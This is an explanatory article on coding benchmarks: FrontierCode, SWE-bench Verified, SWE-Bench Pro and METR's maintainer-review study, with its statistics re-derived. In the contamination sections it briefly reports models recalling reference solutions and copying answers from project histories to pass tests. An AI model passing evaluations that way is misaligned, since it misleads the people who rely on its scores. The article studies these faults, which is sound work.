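# FrontierCode: Cognition's benchmark of whether AI-written code would be merged

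## Coding benchmarks, tests and code review

On June 8, 2026, the AI company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scoring method) for AI agents that write software. Each task is a change to a real open-source project, and the grade depends on whether the people who run that project would accept the agent's work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) put the question this way in *Introducing FrontierCode*: "Would the maintainer actually merge this PR?" The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. Reports about FrontierCode often add that "over half" of AI-written code that passes an older benchmark is unfit to merge. That figure traces back to a separate study from three months earlier by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, which put the share at roughly half.

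Cognition sells the kind of system that its benchmark grades. The company started in 2024, and its main product is Devin, an agent that takes a high-level request, plans the work, then writes, tests and debugs the code, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (2026).

Most earlier coding benchmarks evaluate an agent's code only with automated tests. In an ordinary software project, a person decides after the tests whether to merge the code.

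### From bug report to merged code

Open-source projects usually keep their code on a site such as GitHub, in a repository that stores the files and the history of every change. A user who finds a bug opens an issue, a short public report. Somebody then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code to fix the bug. To offer the patch to the project, its author opens a pull request (PR), which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project.

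The pull request's page includes the discussion, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines the patch adds and removes. The checks build the program and run the project's tests. A test is a small piece of code that calls part of the program with a known input and compares the result with the right answer. A maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, then reads the diff and either approves it or asks for changes. Projects can require reviews and passing checks before merging, as GitHub's *Merging a pull request* explains. After the merge, the patch is part of the project's main code, and other people build on it.

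The human step exists to catch problems that tests miss. Suppose a calendar program crashes when a user exports an event with no title. The program already has a function, `display_title`, that returns "(untitled)" for such events, and every screen uses it. An AI agent fixes the crash by writing the same logic again in the export code, under a new name. It also reorders forty lines unrelated to the bug. The test for this bug exports an untitled event and checks for "(untitled)" in the file. That test and all the older ones pass.

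A maintainer would still send the patch back. If the project is later translated into French, somebody will edit `display_title`, but the exported files will still show "(untitled)" in English. The forty reordered lines also make the diff slower to check and may conflict with other people's unfinished work. Neither fault changes the program's current behaviour, so tests of that behaviour wouldn't catch them.

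### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Benchmark builders settled on tests largely because a maintainer's time is expensive and running a test costs almost nothing. Most of their benchmarks are modeled on *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran the new tests on the code before and after the human fix. They discarded any candidate without at least one test that went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

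In each task the model gets the repository as it stood before the fix, plus the text of the issue, and has to produce a patch. The tests stay hidden from it. The grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- tests that fail on the old code and should pass once somebody has fixed the issue;
- tests that passed before and should still pass, as a check that the patch has broken nothing else.

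A patch has to pass all the tests to count as resolving the issue, and a model's score is the percentage of issues it resolves. The original human patch is the reference solution, but an agent's code doesn't have to resemble it. The best model in the 2023 experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of issues.

Those early models could not explore the repository themselves, so a search program picked some files and pasted them into the prompt. Developers have since put models inside a harness, software such as Claude Code or Codex that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code. A score on these benchmarks reflects both the model and the harness, and the harness can make a large difference. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

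### False positives and false negatives

Hidden tests can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a bad patch that the grader accepts. In the calendar program, a title may be missing because the user never typed one or because they deleted it, and the program may store those two cases differently. If the hidden test covers only the first case, a patch that handles only that case will pass, and the export will still crash for everyone who deleted a title.

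A false negative is a good patch that the grader rejects. OpenAI found a clear example in a SWE-bench task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the reference solution but not in the issue description. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before any of its work is tested.

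The patch with the duplicated title function is harder to classify. Passing it was correct if the grader is supposed to measure whether the code works, but a false positive if it is supposed to measure whether a maintainer would accept the patch. In the second case, better tests would not have helped much. Lu and colleagues say the older benchmarks' tests both misjudge whether code works and fail to measure its quality.

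### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

False negatives were the first problem to get serious attention. The tests in SWE-bench come from old pull requests, and the people who wrote them wanted to check one particular fix and had no reason to consider other solutions. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature will be removed) with the exact wording contributors had agreed on in a discussion the agent never saw.

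OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people on each. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left too much out. OpenAI dropped every task in which any of the three saw a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the sample, and in August 2024 released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Some of that increase may reflect an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

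SWE-Bench Pro is a different set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, built by a different team. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) created it at the data company Scale AI, partly because so many of Verified's tasks were small.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Released | August 2024, by OpenAI | September 2025, by Scale AI |
| Tasks | 500 | 1,865 |
| Source | 12 public Python repositories | 41 repositories in several languages, 18 of them private |
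| Size of the reference solution | One or two lines in 161 of the tasks | At least 10 lines, and 107 on average |
| What the agent receives | The original issue | A rewritten issue, a list of requirements and, where relevant, the names that the tests expect |
| Access | Public | 731 tasks public, 858 held back, 276 from startups' private code |

The extra requirements and names are meant to prevent failures like the one in pylint. They also make the task less natural, because the agent gets far more guidance than a contributor would get from a bug report.

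Deng and colleagues chose repositories to guard against contamination, which happens when a model has seen a benchmark's problems or answers during training. For the public and held-back tasks, they used only projects under copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms. They expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data, but this was a guess. The startups' private code is a firmer safeguard, and scores on it were much lower. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. Contamination and harder code could each explain part of that gap.

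### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Either the models could not do the remaining tasks, or the tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

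They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the description did not mention, as in the pylint case. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features nobody had asked for. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three separate issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests covered all three issues, although the task description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

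The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones its model kept failing and where bad tests would be concentrated. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still enough to make the highest scores unreliable. If those 82 could be solved only by luck or prior knowledge, a model with neither could score at most about 84%, and the leading models were already at 80.9%.

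Models may have solved some tasks using prior knowledge. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning referred to Django adding such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that remembered the project's history could therefore pass a flawed test that an equally capable model without that memory would fail.

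To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over as many as 15 turns per task, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced the reference solution or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the human-written fix word for word. GPT-5 was given the answers and its prompts could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. The post gives examples but no count, so it is good evidence that contamination exists but little help in estimating how many points it adds to a score.

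OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

In February, OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on July 8, a month after FrontierCode appeared, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scores on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 249.

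This time the tests clearly erred in both directions. Some were again too strict, but the engineers also judged that tests that checked too little were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, so some of the passes on Pro went to incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models had copied the answers from the projects' change histories.

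Outsiders cannot easily repair either benchmark from these audits. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without the task-by-task labels, so nobody else can drop the bad tasks and recompute the scores. OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models. Such tasks could avoid many of the faults of reused pull requests. But the calendar patch with its duplicated function would still pass unless the developers also found a way to grade what a reviewer sees in the diff.

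## Where the "over half unmergeable" figure comes from

The "over half" figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published on March 10, 2026. To find out how many test-passing patches a project would reject, METR had four maintainers review patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified.

### How the finding became attached to FrontierCode

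When Cognition launched FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues cited METR's experiments as one reason for building a new benchmark. They gave no percentage, writing only that high-scoring models "often produce patches that wouldn't be accepted by human maintainers". They were referring to both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but METR's maintainers had reviewed patches only for Verified.

The same day, a post by swyx, a writer whom Lu and colleagues list as an outside contributor to the benchmark, gave the share as "more than half" and credited METR. The newsletter Latent Space (2026), whose writers also contributed to FrontierCode, likewise presented METR's study as separate work. The news site Digg then ran a headline attributing the finding to FrontierCode, but later changed it.

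The figure could not have come from FrontierCode's scores, because they describe patches for FrontierCode's own tasks. Attributing it to FrontierCode makes the finding look newer than it is, because the models METR tested came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, while FrontierCode's launch results include models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Readers can also mistake one study for two if they take FrontierCode's supposed "over half" as confirmation of METR's "roughly half".

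### What the maintainers reviewed

METR recruited the maintainers by cold email, paid them by the hour and offered a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The five models passed the tests about as often on those 95 as on the whole benchmark, so the sample does not look unusually hard or easy.

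The patches came from runs that Epoch AI had already made with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR removed leftover debugging files, since nobody had told the agents to clean up. It then uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, with the code as it was when the issue was open. The maintainers read the diffs on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. They also gave a main reason for each rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

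The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good patches. Those 31 covered 27 issues, and METR found a valid patch for only one of the issues. It therefore counted every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject.

OpenAI's audit of Verified gives reason to doubt that assumption, because it had found many tests that rejected valid solutions. METR's 31 patches are weak evidence for the assumption, because they came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. If the tests reject many good patches, METR has underestimated the share of all attempts that maintainers would merge. The error would not change its finding about patches that passed the tests, since the maintainers reviewed those directly.

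METR also mixed in 47 golden patches, the human-written fixes that the projects had merged. It picked them at random from about half of the 95 issues. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but METR did not tell them which. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognizable patterns and a maintainer might remember a fix that went into their own project.

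Because several models had attempted each issue, a maintainer could see the same issue many times. METR spread the patches over successive waves, with no issue appearing twice in one wave, and checked whether maintainers grew stricter or more lenient over time. It found no measurable change, as the acceptance rate shifted by 1.6 percentage points per wave, well within the standard error of 3.7 points (a measure of how much a result could vary by chance).

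In METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller forerunner with 18 tasks and one model, METR's own staff had done the reviewing.

### The golden baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches and asked for changes to the rest, though their own projects had once merged all of this code. Most of the rejected patches seem to have been close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers rated the golden patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way.

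Some rejections of AI-written patches must reflect the same inconsistency. METR corrects for it by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, which it calls the golden baseline. In its example, if maintainers merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. The test scores need no correction, because every golden patch passes the tests.

The division assumes that reviewers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. On that assumption, 34 acceptances out of 100 imply 50 good patches, 16 of which the reviewers wrongly rejected. Real reviewers also accept some bad patches, and to that extent the adjustment overstates the models' performance. But if the maintainers remembered some golden patches and judged them more leniently, the true baseline is below 68% and METR's correction was too small.

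### "Roughly half" and "over half"

METR's main result is that more attempts passed the tests than maintainers would merge. Averaged over the five models, the difference was 34.9 percentage points. Dividing the merge rates by the golden baseline narrows it to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

Both gaps are fractions of all attempts, including those that failed the tests. The "over half" claim concerns only the patches that passed, so it needs a different calculation. The two gaps contain enough information to do it. Call the average test pass rate *g* and the average merge rate *m*:

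- before adjustment, *g* − *m* = 34.9;
- after adjustment, *g* − *m* / 0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives a merge rate of about 23% and a test pass rate of about 58%. The pass rate is close to the 57% from the patch counts, which show 265 passes out of roughly 465 usable attempts.

Of every 100 attempts, about 58 pass the tests. The maintainers would merge 23 of those and reject the other 35, which is 60% of the patches that passed. The adjustment raises the 23 to 33 and leaves a shortfall of 24, or a little over 40% of the patches that passed.

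| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between tests and maintainers, over all attempts | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Share of test-passing patches not mergeable, average | About 60% | About 42% |
| The same share, from best to worst model | About a half to two-thirds | About a quarter to a half |

The percentages in the lower two rows follow from the gaps and from METR's statement that raw merge rates were roughly one-third to one-half of the test pass rates. "Over half" is accurate for the raw data. METR writes "roughly half" and says this holds "even after adjusting for noise in maintainer merge decisions". With that adjustment, "roughly half" is fair for the weakest models but generous for the average.

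Press coverage sometimes mixed these quantities. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reported the raw range, with maintainers rejecting between half and two-thirds of test-passing patches, depending on the model. It then said the merge rate was 24.2 points below the test scores, which is true only after the adjustment.

METR's standard error of 2.7 also understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the golden baseline. That baseline is based on just 47 patches and could easily be off by seven points. The adjusted gap would be about 20 points if the true baseline were 61%, and about 27 if it were 75%.

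The choice of reviewers probably matters more. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has stricter standards or METR happened to recruit a strict maintainer. Four different reviewers might have produced a noticeably different average. Still, the gap was large in all three projects, so its existence does not depend on one person's taste.

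METR also tried a more lenient criterion, counting a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR describes the results as very similar, but the raw gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. The smaller gap amounts to about 41% of the test-passing patches, so "over half" is not true under this criterion, even before any adjustment.

### Why the maintainers rejected patches

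METR sorted the rejections by their main cause. Some patches failed to fix the reported problem or contained bugs. Others fixed it but broke something else in the project. The rest were rejected mainly for poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch many patches of the first two kinds, but not quality problems such as the calendar program's duplicated title function. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasizes that basic functional failures caused a meaningful share of the rejections. The gap METR measured therefore comes partly from flaws in the tests and partly from things that tests do not measure.

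The mix changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More of its patches passed the tests, and then failed review only because of code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality.
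- GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in code quality, although it passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4.

GPT-5's result shows why ranking models by tests passed can mislead someone choosing between them. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the maintainers saw a clear difference in how it wrote code.

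Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, told LeadDev that good and bad style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion. He also noted that the maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. The golden baseline partly addresses the objection about style, because the same maintainers reviewed the human patches and accepted 68% of them. But the human authors had written for these particular projects, and many would have known what the maintainers liked.

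People who later fix or extend a project's code rely on its conventions, so a patch that ignores them makes that work harder even if the patch itself works. METR's categories do not separate rejections for this reason from rejections over quibbles that another maintainer would have let pass.

### Whether acceptance is rising more slowly than test scores

METR also compared the models by release date and found that the test pass rate rose faster than the adjusted merge rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). Before adjustment, the difference was 15.5 points a year. Together these figures imply that the test pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18, which would mean that maintainers accepted more of the code from newer models.

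METR rightly calls this evidence weak. The adjusted difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It also depends heavily on GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not state of the art on SWE-bench Verified at its release. Without GPT-5, the difference drops to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, and could easily be zero. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' acceptance rose faster than the test scores, the opposite of the overall trend.

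In a second analysis, METR estimated one time horizon from the tests and another from the maintainers' decisions. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Issues on which the patch passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
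| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The difference looks large partly because of the method. SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, and its estimates of human time come in broad ranges such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR had to extend a fitted curve beyond most of the data to estimate a horizon of two minutes. It considers it well established that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but draws no conclusion about whether the two horizons are growing at different speeds.

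Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much bolder conclusion from the same five models, arguing that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. The blogger tried three descriptions of the merge rates: a steady rise, a single step up followed by a plateau, and no change. For each one, the blogger left out one model at a time, fitted the description to the other four and measured the error in predicting the missing merge rate. The no-change description had the smallest error (0.0100), ahead of the step (0.0117) and the steady rise (0.0129).

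Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. Leaving out the first or last model can change the slope of a rising line a lot, which gives a flat line an advantage. The flat line even beat the step, although METR saw a large increase in accepted patches between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A method that misses a change of that size could miss later progress too. The reanalysis does show that the data provide little support for a steady rise, which is close to METR's own caution about trends.

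Readers of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong objected to its choice of models. The series runs from two Sonnets to an Opus, then GPT-5 and another Sonnet, so it mixes companies and model tiers. One reader thought a series of flagship models would show a clearer trend, and pointed out that the post's series stops just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many programmers regarded as a marked improvement.

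### What the study's design leaves open

The agents had one attempt at each issue. When a human contributor's pull request needs work, the maintainer usually comments on it, and the contributor revises and resubmits it. The golden patches had already been through any review their projects required, so METR was comparing agents' first drafts with people's finished work. Another LessWrong reader guessed that maintainers accept fewer than half of human pull requests on the first pass, but offered no data. If agents can fix most of the problems maintainers point out, the rejection rate overstates how much of their work is unusable. METR suggests that a future study could compare how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch.

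METR objects to reading a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified as meaning that an agent can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. It does not tell people to stop using benchmarks to compare models, and it does not claim a fundamental limit on what agents can do. It thinks that better prompts, and more effort to draw out the models' abilities, could resolve many of the remaining problems with quality and project standards.

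METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because SWE-bench does not ask agents to write them. Many projects would refuse a bug fix without a test, so the maintainers would presumably have rejected more of the AI-written patches under their normal rules. FrontierCode, by contrast, grades the tests that agents write.

The lack of automated checks could have affected the result in either direction. METR could not keep the checks working on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them to do their best. Some maintainers may have rejected working code because they could not try it out, while others may have missed faults that the checks would normally detect.

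The issues are also old, so a maintainer may judge patches by standards that the project adopted later. This would lower acceptance of both human and AI-written patches, so the golden baseline should correct for much of the effect.

The sample covers 3 of the benchmark's 12 repositories, all established Python projects, and uses only Epoch AI's harness, which tended to produce lower scores than the model developers reported. METR guesses that a better harness would raise the test scores and the merge rates about equally, but it did not check. The tasks were also small. Their golden patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in METR's 2025 study. A longer patch gives a reviewer more to object to, so the March figures may not apply to larger changes.

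The most serious limit on using the figure today is the age of the study's models. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months and that even gaps of two to ten times close quickly at that rate. If the maintainers' time horizon grew at that pace, it would go from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 8 minutes to 50 minutes in roughly 8 to 16 months. METR's data are too noisy to show whether it has grown that fast.

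Only another round of reviews could show what share of current models' test-passing patches these maintainers would reject, and METR does not appear to have run one. As of November 22, 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its smaller research updates, contained no repeat of the study with 2026 models.

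## How maintainers built the 150 tasks

For FrontierCode, Cognition had maintainers write down their standards for each task in advance, so that software could apply them to any number of patches. METR had maintainers read every patch themselves.

### What a task contains

Each FrontierCode task has five parts:

- the project's repository at a fixed point in its history, called the base commit, before anyone made the change;
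- a short description of the change;
- the project's guidelines on testing, style and linting (automated checks for formatting and common mistakes);
- a reference solution;
- a rubric, the list of criteria for grading a patch.

The agent gets the repository, the description and the guidelines, but not the reference solution or the rubric. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it then works alone in a container, an isolated copy of the project's software environment. Lu and colleagues compare the guidelines to an AGENTS.md file, which many projects use to give coding agents instructions.

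Their launch post includes one task in full, from a C++ command-line tool called jsonschema. The description is about 50 words long. The agent must add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the usual channel for reporting problems, and must use it for every warning in the codebase. The guidelines specify the command for formatting the code, where to add tests and which testing tools to use.

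Most of the work is finding every place that prints a warning and replacing the old code. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed on warnings that span several lines. It sent the first line through `LOG_WARNING()` and wrote the others directly to standard error. The output is the same, but if the project later redirects its warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will reach the file. This is a blocker in the rubric, so the patch scores zero.

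### Who built the tasks

More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from 36 repositories that they help maintain. Lu and colleagues report that each task took over 40 hours, including rounds of revision with Cognition's researchers. That comes to at least 6,000 hours for all 150 tasks, which explains why FrontierCode is so much smaller than SWE-Bench Pro.

Deng and colleagues found Pro's tasks by searching projects' histories for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) that together resolved an issue. FrontierCode's maintainers chose their tasks by hand from chains of pull requests and from freeform requests.

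A chain of pull requests can show a maintainer what the first attempt missed. In the calendar program, the first might stop the crash, a second might handle deleted titles, and a third might replace the duplicated logic with a call to `display_title`. A task based only on the first would have a poor reference solution. A maintainer who remembers all three can ask for the final result in the task and write criteria that check for the earlier mistakes.

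### Smaller patches, stricter grading

Cognition compares its tasks with those of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch, and its graders check what a program does without requiring a particular implementation. The typical sizes in the table come from *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an independent guide to the tasks.

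| | FrontierCode | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 150 | 1,865 | 113 |
| Repositories | 36 | 41 | 91 |
| Languages | Three times as many as Pro | Mainly Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go | 5 |
| Source of tasks | Chains of pull requests and freeform requests | Pairs of consecutive commits | Written from scratch |
| Task description | A third as long as Pro's | Issue, requirements and expected names | Median of 273 words |
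| Reference solution | Smaller than DeepSWE's | 107 changed lines on average | Median of 612 added lines |

Three times Pro's four main languages would be about a dozen, so the 150 tasks would average only 12 or 13 per language. That is too few to show much about how well a model writes any one of them.

A benchmark builder can make tasks harder by making them bigger. On SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that success rates fell sharply as the number of files in the reference solution grew. Cognition chose to keep the patches smaller and grade them more strictly, which lets it test whether an agent makes a modest change carefully, as the agent that wrote the calendar patch did not.

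Strict grading can also make a task look harder than it is. If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, it will pass a task with five blockers 59% of the time and a task with ten only 35%. Adding blockers lowers the pass rate whether or not a maintainer would really refuse a patch over them, so the difficulty is meaningful only if the maintainers chose their blockers well.

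Lu and colleagues say FrontierCode is harder for agents than DeepSWE despite its smaller patches. This is clear for FrontierCode's hardest tasks but not for the full set of 150. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports a 59% pass rate for Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 51.8% on the full FrontierCode set. A failed FrontierCode attempt gets zero and a passing one gets at most full marks, so the model's pass rate there was at least 51.8% and may have been about the same as on DeepSWE.

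The two benchmarks also rank the leading models differently. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 67% to 59% on DeepSWE, but scored less than half as high as Opus on FrontierCode's hardest tasks. METR's maintainers had seen a similar mismatch between tests passed and code quality in GPT-5. The benchmarks also use different harnesses, so code quality may not fully explain the reversal.

### What a short prompt tests

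Lu and colleagues think older benchmarks give agents too much guidance, and want agents to infer what the maintainer intends. One task in Pro is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements specify the function to write, the file to put it in, and even a warning to log if a search returns more than one book. An agent can follow them without working out much about the project.

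Real requests are often much vaguer. The company that makes the code editor Cursor built a benchmark, CursorBench, from developers' actual sessions. In one task, the whole prompt is an error report followed by the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. A detailed prompt can also reveal what a reviewer would look for. If the calendar task's prompt included an instruction to use `display_title`, the task could no longer test whether the agent looks for existing code before writing its own.

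Pro's designers had a practical reason to include that much detail. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and expected names, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions, although the models may also have misunderstood some of the shorter requests. Either way, a benchmark with short prompts needs a grader that accepts different valid solutions, so Cognition had to develop new grading methods.

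A flexible grader doesn't help if the rubric includes a requirement the agent had no way of knowing. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI counted tests for unrequested features as faults. The `LOG_WARNING()` blocker is a borderline case. Under the task description, the agent must "encapsulate all warning logs" in the new function, which an experienced C++ programmer might well take to include every line of a warning. But neither the description nor the guidelines mention multi-line messages, and the "Style guidelines" section only specifies which commit to start from.

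An unstated requirement is fair if a careful contributor could learn it from the repository. If jsonschema already prints its other long messages in a single statement, the agent should have noticed and done the same. Lu and colleagues don't say whether jsonschema does this.

They say the agent gets the same context as a human contributor, but a human can ask the maintainer a question. Human contributors also get review comments, and one sentence would probably be enough to fix the `LOG_WARNING()` patch. The developer who types "fix" into Cursor can also correct a wrong guess. FrontierCode gives no credit for work that would be mergeable after one review comment.

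Task authors can also overlook gaps in their own prompts, because they already know what they meant. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, checked DeepSWE for requirements that the prompt left out and that most models with passing attempts had ignored. It found at least one such requirement in 29 of the 113 tasks, although DeepSWE's creators had written and reviewed the prompts. In two tasks it examined closely, the prompt had two sensible readings, and the reference solution followed only one of them.

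DeepSWE's official tests accepted the attempts in both of those tasks, so the ambiguity did not hurt the agents' results. On FrontierCode, the same kind of ambiguity could become a blocker. Cognition's reviewers looked for unfair criteria, and its researchers solved a random subset of tasks themselves. But the launch post gives no scores for people, so it is hard to tell how many of the unstated requirements a skilled newcomer to the project would meet.

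### Diamond, Main and Extended

Cognition reports results for three nested sets of tasks. Diamond contains the 50 hardest, Main the 100 hardest and Extended all 150. Latent Space traces the idea of an extremely hard top tier to FrontierMath, a math benchmark that also inspired FrontierCode's name.

Cognition doesn't explain in its launch post how it decided which tasks were hardest. It may have asked the maintainers, counted the criteria in each rubric or looked at which tasks the models failed. It had no standard measure of difficulty to use. According to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), earlier benchmark research had not explained why some tasks are harder than others.

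Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. Diamond's 50 tasks make up half of Main, so the model must have averaged about 55% on Main's other 50 tasks (2 × 34.3 − 13.4). The same method gives about 87% for the 50 tasks that are only in Extended (3 × 51.8 − 2 × 34.3). The scores of Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model at launch, follow a similar pattern.

| Group of tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
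|---|---|---|
| The 50 in Diamond | 13% | 4% |
| The 50 in Main but not Diamond | about 55% | about 28% |
| The 50 only in Extended | about 87% | about 79% |

These figures are approximate, because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning effort, which may differ between sets. But the groups are far apart for both models, which suggests but doesn't prove that Cognition used model results to sort the tasks. If people had sorted them by guessing their difficulty, they would probably have put some tasks that models solve easily into Diamond, and some that models struggle with into Extended.

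If so, the low Diamond scores are partly a product of the selection, because choosing the third of the tasks on which models do worst lowers the average. Diamond would still be useful for comparing models and tracking progress, but the 13.4% score would be weak evidence of how often an agent's work is mergeable in general.

Chance could lower the scores further if Cognition used the same runs to choose the tasks and to report the results. Suppose a model has exactly a 50% chance of passing each of 150 tasks and tries each one five times. Through bad luck alone, its pass rate on the 50 tasks with the worst results will average about 27%, but in a fresh set of runs it would average 50% on those same tasks. FrontierCode's tasks surely differ in real difficulty, so the effect would be smaller. It would be largest for the models whose results Cognition used to sort the tasks.

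Selecting tasks that models fail also tends to select faulty tasks. Most of the problems in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified were faulty. The share is probably far lower in FrontierCode, whose tasks were reviewed much more than Verified's, but any task with an impossible blocker would still tend to end up in Diamond.

### What flagship projects can represent

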